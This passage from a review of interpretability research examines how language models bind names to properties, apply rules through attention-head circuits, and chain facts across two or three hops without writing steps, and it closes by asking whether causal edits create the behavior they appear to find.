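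The addresses may still matter for longer deductions. In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses of later facts lay closer together, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. Zhou suggests that this crowding may help explain why models' reasoning changes when someone reorders the premises.

### Binding names to properties

Finding the right sentence is no use unless the model also keeps track of who has which property. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models do this by adding matching vectors to the activations of the two words. They observed this in every sufficiently large model they studied from the Pythia and LLaMA families. If a prompt says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the activations are approximately

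Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₁ and Z(Laos) = f(Laos) + b₁′,

Z(Bob) = f(Bob) + b₂ and Z(Peru) = f(Peru) + b₂′.

The f terms identify the words, and the b terms link Alice to Laos and Bob to Peru. Swapping b₁ and b₂ makes the model answer that Alice lives in Peru and Bob lives in Laos, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used these links to read whole statements from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2. They trained simple probes to recognize names, countries, foods and occupations. They then paired each country, food or occupation with the name whose binding vector matched it best, which gave statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

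The difficult part was to find the directions in which binding vectors match. The researchers shifted the activations of both pairs to a midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then nudged the first name in a direction x and its country in a direction y, and nudged the second pair the opposite way. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises if x and y match. The matrix of second derivatives,

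H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF,

therefore shows which directions restore the link between a name and a country. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough.

To test these directions, Feng and colleagues wrote prompts about three people and swapped two people's activations along only these 50 directions. The model then gave each of those two the other's country and still gave the third person the right one. The swap worked for all three pairs, even though the researchers had found the directions using prompts about two people.

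The probes recovered all six statements about two people in 97% of simple prompts. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompts as short stories, the probes recovered the complete set only 55% of the time, but the overlap between the recovered and true statements was 90%. The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. Adding "Always answer the opposite" to the start of the simple prompts changed the model's answers but left the stored facts nearly intact. With that instruction, asking the model questions gave a completely correct set 7% of the time, while the probes gave one 98% of the time.

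The prompt states all these facts, so the experiment involves no hops or forks. The probe could recover "Rex is a zumpus", but nobody has shown that it could recover "Rex is a tumpus". The probe would also need changes to handle rules. Its measure of how well two words match is symmetric, so it identifies who lives where only because one word is a name and the other a country. "Every zumpus is a yumpus" joins two words of the same kind, so a symmetric match wouldn't show which category includes the other.

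Later work suggests that position plays a large part in binding. Feng and colleagues had already noticed that their directions partly captured word order. Zhou cites Prakash and colleagues, who found that models use markers of order to retrieve linked information, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found that this mechanism gets noisy in the middle of long lists. Models then rely more on other mechanisms, including one based on the words themselves.

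Models may also have difficulty combining many such links into a single representation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes prompts in which objects move among seven boxes. Probes on the final token of Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of what every box contained. The model could still store each box's contents at other tokens in the prompt, so the result is mainly evidence against a complete record at the final token, where the model answers.

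### A circuit for applying one rule

*A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) studies a problem in which the model has to apply a rule as well as find a fact. In one version, C follows from either A or B, and E follows from D. The prompt states that A and D are true and B is false, then asks about C.

The prompt includes four or six worked examples, so the model answers with a short proof that starts "A is true". The researchers analyzed the forward pass that produces the proof's first word, "A". To get this word right, the model has to find the rule about C and then choose the fact that satisfies it. When the models made mistakes on "or" problems, they always got this first word wrong.

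To find the parts responsible, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word from A to D. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which pass information from some tokens to others. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the run with question E into the run with question C and measured how far the scores moved from A toward D. Only a few heads had much effect. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads formed a circuit with four families, which the table lists roughly in the order they act.

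| Family | Layers | What a typical head attends to | Score without this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19–23 | The conclusion of the rule in question, with over 85% of its attention | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 20–24 | The variable in question, with about 50%, to carry what the first family found to the last token | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 24–26 | The sentence with the relevant fact, with about 60% | 0.17 |
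| Decision | 28–30 | The correct first word, with about 80% | −1.11 |

The last column comes from a test of whether the circuit is sufficient. Let Δ be the normal gap between the scores for A and D. The researchers kept a set of heads running normally, fixed every other head to its output from the second prompt, and measured the new gap, Δ′. A ratio

Δ′ / Δ

of 1 means that these heads restore the normal preference for A, and −1 means that the model prefers D just as strongly. With all 13 heads, the ratio was 0.94. With any family missing, it fell to 0.17 or less, so each family is necessary for the circuit to work.

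However, the two prompts differ only in the variable named in the question. The rules and facts come before the question, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations at the rules and facts are identical in both runs. Fixing the other heads therefore preserves anything the model computed from the premises before the question. The test shows that 13 heads are nearly enough to turn the question into the right first word, but it doesn't show that they alone process the rules and facts.

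Hong and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are "lazy" because they do little with the premises until they reach the question. Other edits support this. When the researchers swapped the facts' truth values, the fact-processing heads had the strongest effect, and those heads act after the question. In small three-layer models that the researchers trained on the same task, by contrast, a partial answer was already readable after the second layer. In Qin and colleagues' terms, the pretrained models look more like retrospective composition and the small ones more like prospective composition.

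The circuit also works backward from the question to a rule and then to a fact. This avoids the only choice in the problem, because a solver working forward could start with either "A is true" or "D is true". The deduction takes only one hop. In Rex's problem, a solver using the same method would find the rule that yumpuses are tumpuses and then look for the fact that Rex is a yumpus, which no sentence states.

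The model would need a second round to derive that fact. It could write out the first result and run the circuit again, which is plausible because Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads later in the proof. To do both rounds in one forward pass, it would need other heads in later layers that do the same jobs. Hong and colleagues didn't test longer chains. The circuit also changes with model size. In Gemma-2-27B, the fact-processing heads often affect the output directly, without going through the decision heads, and some other heads respond to "and" and "or".

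### Two and three hops without written steps

Most research on multi-step deductions that large models make without writing out the steps uses facts from training. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" directly, a model has to recall John Lennon (the bridge entity) and then Yoko Ono. The question gives both relations to follow, so the model takes two steps and doesn't have to choose between paths.

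A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both hops, because it may have seen "Imagine" and Yoko Ono in the same text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses invented facts, which gives more control.

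Researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions, which ask where a person's spouse was born, with answers so the models could learn the format. The models then had to answer the same kind of question about the other couples. They knew the individual facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but when they didn't, their accuracy was no better than chance.

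The order of the layers alone doesn't seem to explain this failure. A model that stores the fact about Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage would identify Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were stored at random depths, about half of these pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first facts in layers 0–12 and the second facts in layers 12–24, and it still failed. It failed again when they trained the activations at the description of the spouse to identify the spouse, because the effect of this training didn't carry over to new couples.

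The models did better in three other settings:

- **Both facts in one training document.** Llama answered some of the new two-hop questions correctly. The researchers suggest that seeing Russ and Showing together may have taught it a direct link between them, in which case it didn't need two hops.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** Llama again had some success without fine-tuning, even with facts about ten other couples mixed in. This is the closest match to Rex's problem, since the model has to combine premises it has just read.
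- **One invented fact and one real one.** The researchers taught Llama, for example, that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala and asked who created that language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

The last result is the best evidence that Llama can combine separately learned facts, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to the creator of Scala. But Llama succeeded in only about a third of the cases where it knew both facts. If it had combined them every time, it would have scored around 64%.

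Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures come from how models encode the bridge entity. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to output "Hay", but looking up her birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the two encodings may not match. A real entity such as Scala has appeared in many roles during pretraining, which might explain why it works better as a bridge. The researchers didn't test this, and they describe the success with one real fact as surprising.

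Evidence from inside the models also suggests that deductions can fail after the first hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models often retrieved the bridge entity, but the higher layers didn't use it and the deduction failed. Balesni and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-hop circuits and shortcuts from the question to the answer. A patch can help tell these apart. Replacing the model's internal representation of John Lennon with that of another performer should change the answer to that performer's spouse if the model uses the bridge entity, but should have little effect if it takes a shortcut.

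The hops may not always happen one after another, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses two-, three- and four-hop questions to challenge the assumption that each hop happens in later layers than the previous one. If the final answer can appear before the bridge entity, finding both in the activations doesn't show that the model derived one from the other.

Newer models are much better at such questions. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports tests using questions built from facts the models had already learned, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without writing any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

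The three-hop scores are close to the squares of the two-hop scores, which are 36% for Gemini and about 10% for Opus. We would expect this if a three-hop question required two joins between facts, and each join succeeded as often as the single join in a two-hop question. At that rate, Gemini would answer only about 2% of five-hop questions. The scores show that a forward pass can chain a few recalled facts, but they don't measure how a model would choose between branches, since the questions have no forks.

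### Whether an edit creates the behavior it finds

An edit can control an answer through a state that the model may not need, as in the addition experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. It may also push the model into a state that never occurs without editing.

Feng and colleagues also looked for binding directions with distributed alignment search, the trial-swap method that Geiger and colleagues use. In prompts about three people, the directions it found could exchange the first two people's countries but not those of the second and third. Propositional probes that used these directions almost never recovered a complete set of statements, while probes that used the directions found from the derivatives did so 97% of the time. The search had found a way to change the answers it was trained on, but not a general record of who has which property.

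Feng and colleagues acknowledge that even the better directions may include some that are unrelated to binding, or may miss part of it. In prompts about three people, the similarity measure based on these directions didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, although swaps between those two worked.

Zhou's evidence holds up better against the objection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made from lists of names without the facts, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Copying in a whole state that had occurred naturally in another run also worked. But Zhou's edits add or replace addresses without removing them, so they don't show that the model would fail if it had no addresses. The addresses explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma, so the models may also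 have other ways to find a fact.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the circuit was enough by running it with the other heads fixed, and whether each family of heads was needed by removing that family from the circuit. The fixed heads kept their outputs from a real prompt that asked a different question, which put the model in a mixed state that no single prompt would produce. It would also be useful to remove each family from an otherwise normal model, because other heads might compensate for the loss.

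An edit is most convincing when the resulting answer depends on the rest of the new prompt. If the edit changes the intermediate category to dumpus, the model should answer "rompus" when dumpuses are rompuses and "lorpus" when they are lorpuses. An edit that only made "rompus" more likely would do so under either rule. Zhou's ordinal vectors pass this kind of test for single facts, since the answer comes from the new list.

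Researchers could extend the same test to longer proofs by changing the intermediate conclusion at each hop and checking that every later conclusion changes to match. None of these experiments does this for a proof with a fork, where the two accounts differ most. In Rex's original problem, a model that follows both branches at once should represent both yumpus and dumpus at the same time. Replacing yumpus with another category should then change whether the model answers that Rex is a tumpus, but not whether it answers that he is a rompus. If the model follows only one branch, replacing the category on the other should change neither answer.
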